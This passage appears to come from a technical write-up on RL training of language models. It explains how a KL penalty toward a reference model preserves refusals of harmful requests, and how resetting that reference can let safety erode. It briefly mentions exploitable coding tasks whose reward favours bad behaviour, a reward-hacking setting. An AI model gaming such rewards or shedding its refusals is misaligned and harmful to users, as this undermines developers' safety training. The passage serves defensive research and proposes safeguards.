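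The case for safety data is stronger when the training tasks are exploitable, like the coding tasks that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied. The reward on such tasks favours bad behaviour, and a weak KL penalty on coding prompts would do little to counter that.

### After a reference reset

Resetting the reference model to the current policy can remove the safety anchor even if the original reference was safe. Suppose the original model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and the policy complies 10% of the time when the developers reset the reference. The reset reduces the policy's KL on that request from about 0.14 nats to zero. If later training started to restore the lost refusals, the KL penalty would discourage the improvement, because returning to 1% would move the policy 0.07 nats from the new reference.

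Developers usually choose a new reference model on a fixed schedule or by its validation score on reasoning tasks, and neither method tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests. They could test each candidate on harmful prompts before making it the reference, or keep the original safety-trained model as a second, fixed reference for those prompts alone. With the second reference, the policy could move away from the original model on mathematics while remaining anchored to it on harmful requests.
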